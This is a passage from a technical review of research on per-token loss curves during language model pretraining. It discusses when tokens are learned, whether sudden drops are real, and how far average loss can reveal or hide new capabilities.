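However, clear steps are more likely in the arithmetic task, because each expression has a single right answer and the loss goes to zero once the model can work it out. In ordinary text, several continuations are usually plausible.

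### Which tokens models learn late

Wang and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest on average. Mathematics and factual text came next, followed by question-answering, explicit reasoning and finally code. Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones, which may be due to how the vocabulary divides Chinese text or how much of it the corpus contains. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones.

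The model also took longer to learn tokens that need a long context. For each token instance, the researchers found the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave the model 90% of its full performance. The average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to and beyond 256 tokens. Chang and colleagues had found a matching order over short distances when they compared their models with n-gram tables, which predict a token from the few tokens just before it. The models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, then the tables for two, three, four and five tokens in turn.

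These patterns overlap, because code has many rare names and often refers back to distant lines. An average is also a poor guide to the typical token when the distribution has a heavy tail. A few tokens that the model learns very late can make a group's average late, even if the model learned most of the group early.

Chang and colleagues used a regression to separate some of the influences on a token's age of acquisition. The token's frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation, and five other features together added about 2 percentage points. Context length made almost no difference. They measured how much context was available, not how much the model needed, so this finding doesn't contradict the later result.

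Their definition of acquisition also gives frequency an advantage. They date a token's acquisition to the step at which its loss has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000, chance is 10.8 nats. Suppose a token makes up one in 500 of all tokens and its loss eventually falls to 2.5 nats, which puts the halfway mark at about 6.7. A model that predicts the token from its frequency alone already has a loss of 6.2, so it passes the mark without using the context. A later drop, when the model learns to predict the token from the surrounding text, would not change the date.

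A token can be assigned an age of acquisition even if the model never learns it. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 token instances that had very early ages of acquisition and were very unlikely given the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, the loss never got more than 5% better than chance. Most had their lowest loss within the first 1,000 steps and then got worse. Any count of early-learned tokens has to exclude such cases, for instance by requiring a minimum drop in loss.

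### Whether a sigmoid means a sudden drop

Wang and colleagues argue that individual token losses don't follow power laws. They base this on representative curves from three runs, and did not fit a power law or any other shape to single tokens. They later show 50 more tokens, five from each tenth of the range of learning times, so the examples cover the whole run. But they chose tokens with a strong signal, which are the most likely to have a clear step.

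*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, by another team, reports instead that a power law is a good approximation for a substantial fraction of tokens. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models on several amounts of data and recorded the loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints. The curves were varied and often noisy, with no obvious shape in common. A smooth power law appeared only when the researchers averaged the loss over enough tokens.

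Both teams could be fitting the same kinds of curve. A gentle sigmoid looks much like a gradual decline, and even a steep one can fit such a decline fairly well. If a loss falls in a straight line throughout training, the best-fitting abrupt step, placed at the halfway point, accounts for 75% of the variance. For a total fall of 0.815 nats, the root-mean-square difference between the line and the step is only 0.12 nats. With random noise of 0.5 nats at each checkpoint, it would take about 160 checkpoints to separate the two shapes by three standard deviations.

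A power law falls fastest at the start, so a sigmoid fitted to it would tend to have an early learning time. Gradually learned tokens would then add to the early end of the distribution, where most of the learning times are. This makes the late drops more convincing than the early ones, although noise can produce late steps too.

The median width of the drops is about 14 units of time, but Wang and colleagues don't define the unit, so it is hard to tell how sudden the drops are. If one unit is a billion tokens, the median width is 5% of the run, which would count as fairly sudden. If a unit is 1,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, it is 19%, which would not. (If a unit is one step, the typical drop lasts 14 steps, far too short to see with any ordinary spacing of checkpoints.) For tokens learned early, even 5% of the run may be as long as all the training before the drop.

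Wang and colleagues also used a gradual curve, fitting a power law to the loss on each text sample and extrapolating it to decide which training text would be most useful at each stage. A sample contains many tokens, so its loss can be smooth even if the loss on every token in it drops suddenly. Still, they could easily have fitted a power law to the loss on single tokens and compared it with the sigmoid.

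### How much the reconstruction proves

The main result of Wang and colleagues is that convolving the distribution of learning times with one average pulse, as described earlier, reproduces the rate at which the average loss falls. For a model with 19 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, this reconstruction explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variance in the rate across four combinations of training text and tokenizer.

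Much of this success follows from the fits. If the fitted curves average to the true average loss, their slopes average to roughly its rate of fall. This can happen even when the individual fits are poor, because errors on different tokens cancel. Replacing each token's pulse with the average pulse then changes little, as long as the width and size of a drop don't depend strongly on when it happens. None of these conditions requires the drops to be short, so long, gradual declines could pass the same test.

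The distribution of learning times also has a similar shape to the rate at which the loss falls. Convolution with a pulse blurs the distribution by the pulse's width, so this similarity suggests that the fitted pulses are short compared with the spread of learning times. This is the better argument for localised learning, but it concerns only the fitted pulses, and nobody has tested whether they describe the tokens better than gradual curves would.

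The $R^2$ values mostly reflect early training as well. If the rate falls as $1/a$ from step 100 to step 10,000 and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, 91% of the variance comes from the steps before 1,000. A reconstruction that was exact up to step 1,000 but gave half the true rate afterwards would still have an $R^2$ of 0.97. This would not apply if the researchers computed $R^2$ on a logarithmic scale, but they don't mention doing so.

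The paper doesn't make clear which architecture its main results are for. The main text describes the 1.5-billion-parameter model as dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. But according to an appendix, the main experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and the 19-million-parameter models served as a check on dense ones. The appendix may be referring only to the experiments on data and model size, for which the main text also describes mixture-of-experts models.

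Most of the researchers worked at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese internet company that also helped fund the study. The paper includes the author checklist for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but does not state that it passed peer review there. The results are recent and need an independent check.

### One drop, several drops or none

The studies that looked at losses in ordinary text seem to disagree about what a typical token does:

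| Study | What varied | How they analysed the curves | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Model size | Inspected single tokens | Loss on most tokens falls at several sizes |
| Chang and colleagues | Training steps | Flexible curve for each token | Sudden falls and rises that recur across seeds |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Training steps | Clustered tokens by their losses | Sudden drops only very early |
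| Wang and colleagues | Steps, data and model size | One sigmoid for each token | One main drop, at widely varying times |
| *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* | Training data | Power law for each token | No common shape; many tokens close to a power law |

The contrast between one drop and several comes partly from the method. A single sigmoid can fit only one drop, so a token whose loss falls in two steps still gets one learning time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is when the model learns the last pattern it needs. But in the addition example described earlier, learning to add the column lowered the loss by 1.6 nats, and learning to carry then lowered it by only 0.7. If the two steps were far apart, the best-fitting single sigmoid would probably put the learning time at the first.

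Michaud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both looked at model size, so the choice of axis can't explain the difference between their results. But the largest model in the first study had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, while computation per token varied only 12-fold in the second. If a token's loss fell at three sizes spread evenly over the wider range on a logarithmic scale, the narrower range would contain 1.3 of them on average. Many tokens would then show several drops in the first study and one in the second.

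Michaud and colleagues warned that noise could have added false drops to the curves they inspected. Fitting a sigmoid smooths over false drops, but also over small real ones. The true number of drops per token could lie between the two methods' estimates.

Clustering could explain why Kangaslahti and colleagues saw no late drops in ordinary losses. If the 12,600 tokens they followed had learning times spread evenly on a logarithmic axis over the run's 14,000 steps, only about 37 would drop between steps 7,000 and 7,200. A group that small, with different starting levels and noisy curves, would be unlikely to form a cluster. The absence of late clusters is therefore weak evidence against late drops on single tokens.

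Their model was also small and trained on little text, so it may not have learned anything like the code and long-range predictions that a model learns late in a 300-billion-token run.

Differences in method can't account for everything. If the loss on a substantial fraction of tokens really follows a power law, one localised drop describes those tokens poorly on any axis. The larger that fraction is, the less widely the narrower form of the conjecture holds. Wang and colleagues sort tokens into learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned, but they don't report the size of any group for ordinary text, how many fitted curves went up, or how many tokens a second sigmoid would describe better. The closest figure is from the arithmetic task, where about 40% of examples had no main drop within the observed range in at least one of two runs.

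The million loss curves that Wang and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Researchers could hide every fifth checkpoint, fit a power law, one sigmoid and two sigmoids to each token's remaining losses, and compare how well the fits predict the hidden ones. The second sigmoid's extra parameters would not automatically help, because a curve that follows the noise predicts the hidden checkpoints poorly.

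The same data could show how many of the sharp drops are due to noise. Noise should produce about as many sharp rises as sharp drops of the same size, so the number of rises gives an estimate of the number of false drops. That estimate would be too high, because Chang and colleagues found that models forget some predictions, so a few of the rises would be real. Further runs with other seeds could separate real rises from noise, because a real rise should tend to recur at about the same step. This matters most for late drops. In the arithmetic task, the order in which two models learned the examples had a correlation of 0.87 overall, but the agreement was worse for examples later in the order.

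## What average loss can and cannot show about new capabilities

Even if sudden drops are rare in ordinary text, a model could still gain a capability suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. A capability, meaning something the model can reliably do, such as adding numbers or answering exam questions, may affect the loss on very few tokens. Developers could miss such a gain because validation loss is the main measure they follow during pretraining (the long first phase of training on raw text), according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

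### The argument, premise by premise

A smooth average loss curve doesn't rule out a sudden new capability. Some capabilities affect few of the tokens in ordinary text, and the loss on those tokens can fall suddenly while the average barely moves.

The first premise is true of some capabilities and false of others. Carrying a digit helps only in text that contains sums. But repeated names and phrases are common, and nearly every sentence has grammar, which is why induction heads and syntactic attention both visibly changed the average curve. Writing a working program probably requires many skills, some of which help predict a large share of tokens. For such a capability, the premise may hold only for the last rare skill the model was missing.

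The second premise is only that sudden drops can happen, so a few good cases are enough to support it. Induction heads and the arithmetic tasks provide such cases. There is less evidence for drops that all come late in training, are tied to a known capability and don't appear in the average loss. The carrying skill that Kangaslahti and colleagues recovered comes closest, but its hidden drops were in projected losses, which may not match any drop in the loss itself.

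The third premise is arithmetic, and it holds whenever the affected tokens are few enough.

The argument shows that a smooth average loss curve can hide sudden gains in capability, but not that it usually does. To support that much stronger claim, researchers would have to list capabilities in advance, measure when and how fast a model acquired each one, and count how many it acquired suddenly with no visible change in the average. No study described so far has done this. The smooth average alone can't support the claim either, because gradual learning would produce the same curve.

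### How small a drop the average can reveal

If a capability affects a fraction $f$ of tokens and the loss on them falls by $\Delta$, the average loss falls by $f\Delta$. Suppose the loss on one token in 100,000 falls by 5 nats. The model now gives each of those tokens about 150 times as much probability as before, but the average loss has fallen by only 0.00005 nats.

Here is how that compares with other changes between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, around step 100,000:

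| Change in the average | Size in nats | Compared with the drop |
|---|---|---|
| The drop itself | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Chance difference, a new million tokens each time | 0.0042 | 85 times |
| Chance difference, the same million tokens | 0.0005 | 10 times |
| Ordinary downward trend | 0.0029 | 58 times |

The second row assumes, as before, that per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The difference between two averages over $N$ separate tokens then has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/N}$. To reduce this error to a third of the drop, researchers would have to score about 65 billion tokens at each checkpoint, a fifth of what a Pythia model trains on.

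A paired comparison scores the same tokens at both checkpoints and subtracts the losses token by token. A name that was hard to guess at one checkpoint is usually still hard at the next, so most of the variation cancels. If the two lists of losses have a correlation of $r$ and the same standard deviation $s$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{N}}$$

If individual losses change by about half a nat, as in the third row of the table, $r$ is about 0.986 and 900 million tokens would be enough instead of 65 billion. Half a nat is roughly the average change that Mircea and colleagues measured over a doubling of the step count, so checkpoints closer together probably differ less.

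Pairing doesn't remove the trend, because the trend is a real improvement on those same tokens. The last row uses the earlier example, in which the average falls by 0.67 nats per tenfold increase in steps. At that rate, ordinary training lowers the average by 0.00005 nats every 17 steps, so the new capability puts the curve only 17 steps ahead of where it would otherwise be. Scoring more tokens would only measure the combined fall more precisely. Subtracting a fitted trend could work in principle, but the fit would have to predict the ordinary fall to well within 2%.

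The drop would have to affect about one token in 1,700 to double the fall in average loss over those 1,000 steps. Induction heads affected a far larger share of tokens.

The same million tokens contain the evidence, but averaging hides it. About ten of them involve the new capability, and the loss on each of those fell by ten times the typical change.

### What a visible bump can mean

A bump in the average loss curve doesn't show which capability caused it. A fall of 0.1 nats in the average could come from a fall of 2 nats on 5% of tokens or 0.1 nats on all of them. A single bump can also combine several changes, as the steep drop in BERT's loss did.

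A drop in the average loss may also have a cause other than a new capability. Suppose a developer raises the share of computer code in the training data from 20% to 40%, and the loss on code is 1 nat lower than on other text. The average loss on training batches immediately falls by 0.2 nats, although the model has learned nothing. A fixed evaluation set avoids this problem, but a cut in the learning rate can lower the loss on any text, including that set. If the drop is small and spread over nearly all tokens, the optimiser is a more likely cause than a new skill, though a broadly useful skill could look similar.

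Poor tuning can also produce irregularities in a plot of loss against model size, so a kink may show only that one model was tuned better than its neighbour. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, after trying different numbers of training configurations (learning rate and similar settings) for each size. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, they couldn't estimate it reliably, and the estimate was accurate only with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

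Researchers cannot tell what a bump in the average loss curve means without both a comparison, such as the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, and a record of which tokens improved.

### How well average loss predicts test results

Average loss can still be a good measure of overall progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints on 12 tasks in English and Chinese, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and math word problems. When they plotted performance against training loss, all three models fell on the same curve, so a smaller model with more training did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight of the tasks, the rank correlation between loss and performance was −0.95 or stronger,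 where −1 means that every fall in loss came with a rise in performance. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch, showed the same pattern.

On the other four tasks (the two exams and the mathematics problems in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then improved gradually as the loss fell further. A developer who knows about this threshold can learn a good deal from the average loss, but one who has only the results down to a loss of 2.3 would see no sign that exam performance was about to improve. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability. Because they saved a checkpoint only every 43 billion tokens, their data also can't show whether performance rose much faster within one of those intervals.

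The relation between loss and performance depends on the data. Du's team kept the training text, the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) fixed, and they warn that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume more broadly that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. They credit this claim to 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and do not test it on rare skills.

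In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found a simple relation between loss and performance, one that becomes a straight line after a transformation such as exponentiating the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose abruptly.

Average loss can still be useful for the other 61% of tasks. An abrupt S-shaped rise counts as irregular in this classification even if the loss determines exactly where it happens. Such a curve is hard to extrapolate but easy to use once somebody has measured it. Trends that are flat or change direction are a bigger problem for using average loss as a predictor, although some may come from the test set-up. Commonsense QA, a set of multiple-choice questions, changed direction in one study and followed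 a clean trend in another. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar.

The text researchers use to measure average loss also matters, because a different choice can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task. The RedPajama models did better at a given validation loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on programming code.

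Some researchers skip the loss and predict test results from the amount of compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the accuracy $Q$ on each benchmark, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, with

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute. If $\alpha$ is 0.30, each tenfold increase in compute halves $-\ln Q$, so an accuracy of 25% becomes 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, with a maximum of 5.6 on the mathematics problems.

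That is good evidence that many test results are predictable, but the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method therefore predicts how a capability improves after it appears, but is little help in predicting when it will appear. Each benchmark score is also an average over many questions, as Krajewski and colleagues point out. A smooth rise in accuracy could therefore come from sudden gains on single questions.

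Hu and colleagues tested whether averaging throws away useful information. They trained a small neural network to use data from the first fifth of a training run to predict accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of it. The data were the accuracies so far and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. The network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to average loss, even though the curve's predictions used the true later losses.

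About 90% of the improvement came from the accuracy history and the flexible network. The individual token probabilities added the other 10%, or about 0.16 points, while average probabilities gave no benefit over the accuracies alone. Averaging therefore discards information that helps with prediction, but keeping it helped only a little, and no evidence links that gain to sudden drops.

Two publications give reasons for more caution about prediction in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that scores on some benchmarks depend only weakly on pretraining loss, and estimates a high but attainable score for each compute budget instead of an average score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as empirical patterns that may not hold for amounts of compute or data beyond those tried so far.

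Average loss can be a good measure of general ability and still fail to reveal particular new skills. Most benchmarks rely on widely used skills that improve along with everything else, so a model's average loss is a good guide to its score. But a model can learn a rare skill without any visible change in the loss curve.

### Similar losses, different abilities

Retraining the same model with another seed is a stricter test, because the two runs may end with similar losses but different capabilities. Zhao and colleagues found such differences in several settings. In their addition task, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

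Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% between two model sizes, the most common result jumps from 10% to 90%, while the mean rises only from 42% to 58%. Models needed a minimum size to succeed at all, but this was well below the size at which most succeeded.

In the experiment with the partly reset language model, the outcome depended on the share of exam questions in the training data. At 5%, most of the 80 copies had near-zero accuracy because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or better. A model three times as large had no failures at 10%.

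Although the exam losses of the 80 copies formed clusters, their losses on the training text formed a single smooth peak. This is some of the most direct evidence that average loss can miss a difference in ability. It isn't conclusive, because the successful copies could all have been at the lower end of the peak, and Zhao and colleagues don't plot training loss against exam loss.

An experiment on English questions shows a second way average loss can fail to reveal a capability. To turn "The bird that can sing has flown" into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?" A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the bird that sing has flown?" All the question examples in training fit both rules. On new sentences where the rules give different questions, most six-layer models were always right and some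 were always wrong.

The loss on those training questions, however precisely measured, cannot show which rule a model has learned. A case that never occurs in the evaluation text contributes nothing to the average, so this problem differs from dilution, where a rare token still contributes a little.

### Token loss and success at a task

Even when researchers follow the right tokens, a drop in loss on those tokens doesn't guarantee success at a task with many steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. It has a 90% chance on each of eight steps but only a 1% chance on each of the other two, so it succeeds 0.004% of the time. If one of the weak steps improves to 90%, the loss on it falls by 4.5 nats, but the success rate is still only 0.4%. When the other weak step improves in the same way, the success rate reaches 35%.

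Per-token loss also measures something easier than doing the task, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. When the model works on its own, it has to continue from what it has already written, so an early mistake can ruin later steps that it would have predicted well from the correct text.

A model can also start to succeed at a task without a sudden drop in token loss. Small gains on every step can multiply into a large gain on the whole task, as in the earlier example of answers with ten tokens. If the program always picks the most likely token, raising the correct token's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 can turn a wrong choice into a right one, yet it lowers the loss by just 0.2 nats. A problem may also have many good solutions, so a model can learn to solve it in a different way while the loss on the reference solution's wording stays high.

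The same checkpoint can succeed or fail at a task depending on how people use it. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A prompt that asks for intermediate steps can also help. Neither repeated attempts nor a different prompt changes the checkpoint's loss on a fixed text. Training after pretraining can bring out more capabilities, which is why *Prescriptive Scaling* measures what models achieve after that stage.

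### What to monitor besides the average

Several other measurements can reveal changes that the average hides:

| Method | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on chosen subsets | Collecting the right text | Skills that nobody thought to include |
| Stored per-token losses | A little extra computing and storage | Skills absent from the evaluation text |
| Unsupervised clustering | Low for ordinary losses, high for POLCA | Small groups, and clusters that match no skill |
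| Task tests at dense checkpoints | Saving checkpoints and producing answers | Tasks without a test |
| Internal measures | Understanding the circuit, or heavy computing | Internal changes that don't affect the output |

Averaging the loss over a chosen subset of tokens that all depend on one skill keeps unrelated tokens from hiding a drop. If the loss on each of 1,000 such tokens falls by 5 nats, so does their average. Even if only a tenth of the tokens depend on the skill, the average falls by 0.5 nats, far more than the ordinary trend over 1,000 steps. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues and the sentence types of Michaelov and Arnett are examples of this approach. It works best when someone already suspects which skill to look for.

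Hu and colleagues point out that developers who compute a validation loss already have the individual losses, so they only need to skip the averaging. A million losses at two bytes each take 2 megabytes. Storing them at 1,000 points in training takes 2 gigabytes, less than one saved copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters at the same precision. Scoring a million tokens takes roughly a sixth of the compute of one Pythia training step, because scoring needs only about a third of the computation per token and the training batch has twice as many tokens. Scoring them every 100 steps would add less than 0.2% to the compute used for training.

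Loss curves for individual tokens can reveal a new skill only if the evaluation set contains tokens that depend on it. A set of a million tokens will include about ten that depend on a skill needed once in 100,000 tokens, but there is a 90% chance that it will include none for a skill needed once in 10 million. Researchers also have to search the curves for drops, and some of the drops they find will be noise. A drop that related tokens share and that persists over many checkpoints is more convincing than a single steep curve.

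**Clustering.** Clustering can find groups that nobody specified, within the limits described earlier for ordinary losses and for POLCA.

**Task tests** come closest to measuring what people want to know, but they also have sampling noise. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a new skill that matters for 1% of the questions would be hard to see in the overall score. Accuracy can also hide differences between models. Most of the copies that Zhao and colleagues trained with 5% exam questions had near-zero accuracy, but their losses on the answers already formed separate clusters. Recording the loss on each correct answer along with the accuracy would catch such differences.

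Researchers need to know which pattern to look for to detect abrupt changes in a model's attention like those Minegishi and colleagues report. The local learning coefficient can be used without this knowledge, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

Developers don't have to choose every measurement in advance, so they can use one method to follow up on another. If they save checkpoints often and see a jump on a task test, they can go back to the checkpoints on either side of it and measure the loss on new text chosen for that skill. Without those checkpoints, they would have to repeat part of the training run to find out how sudden the change was.
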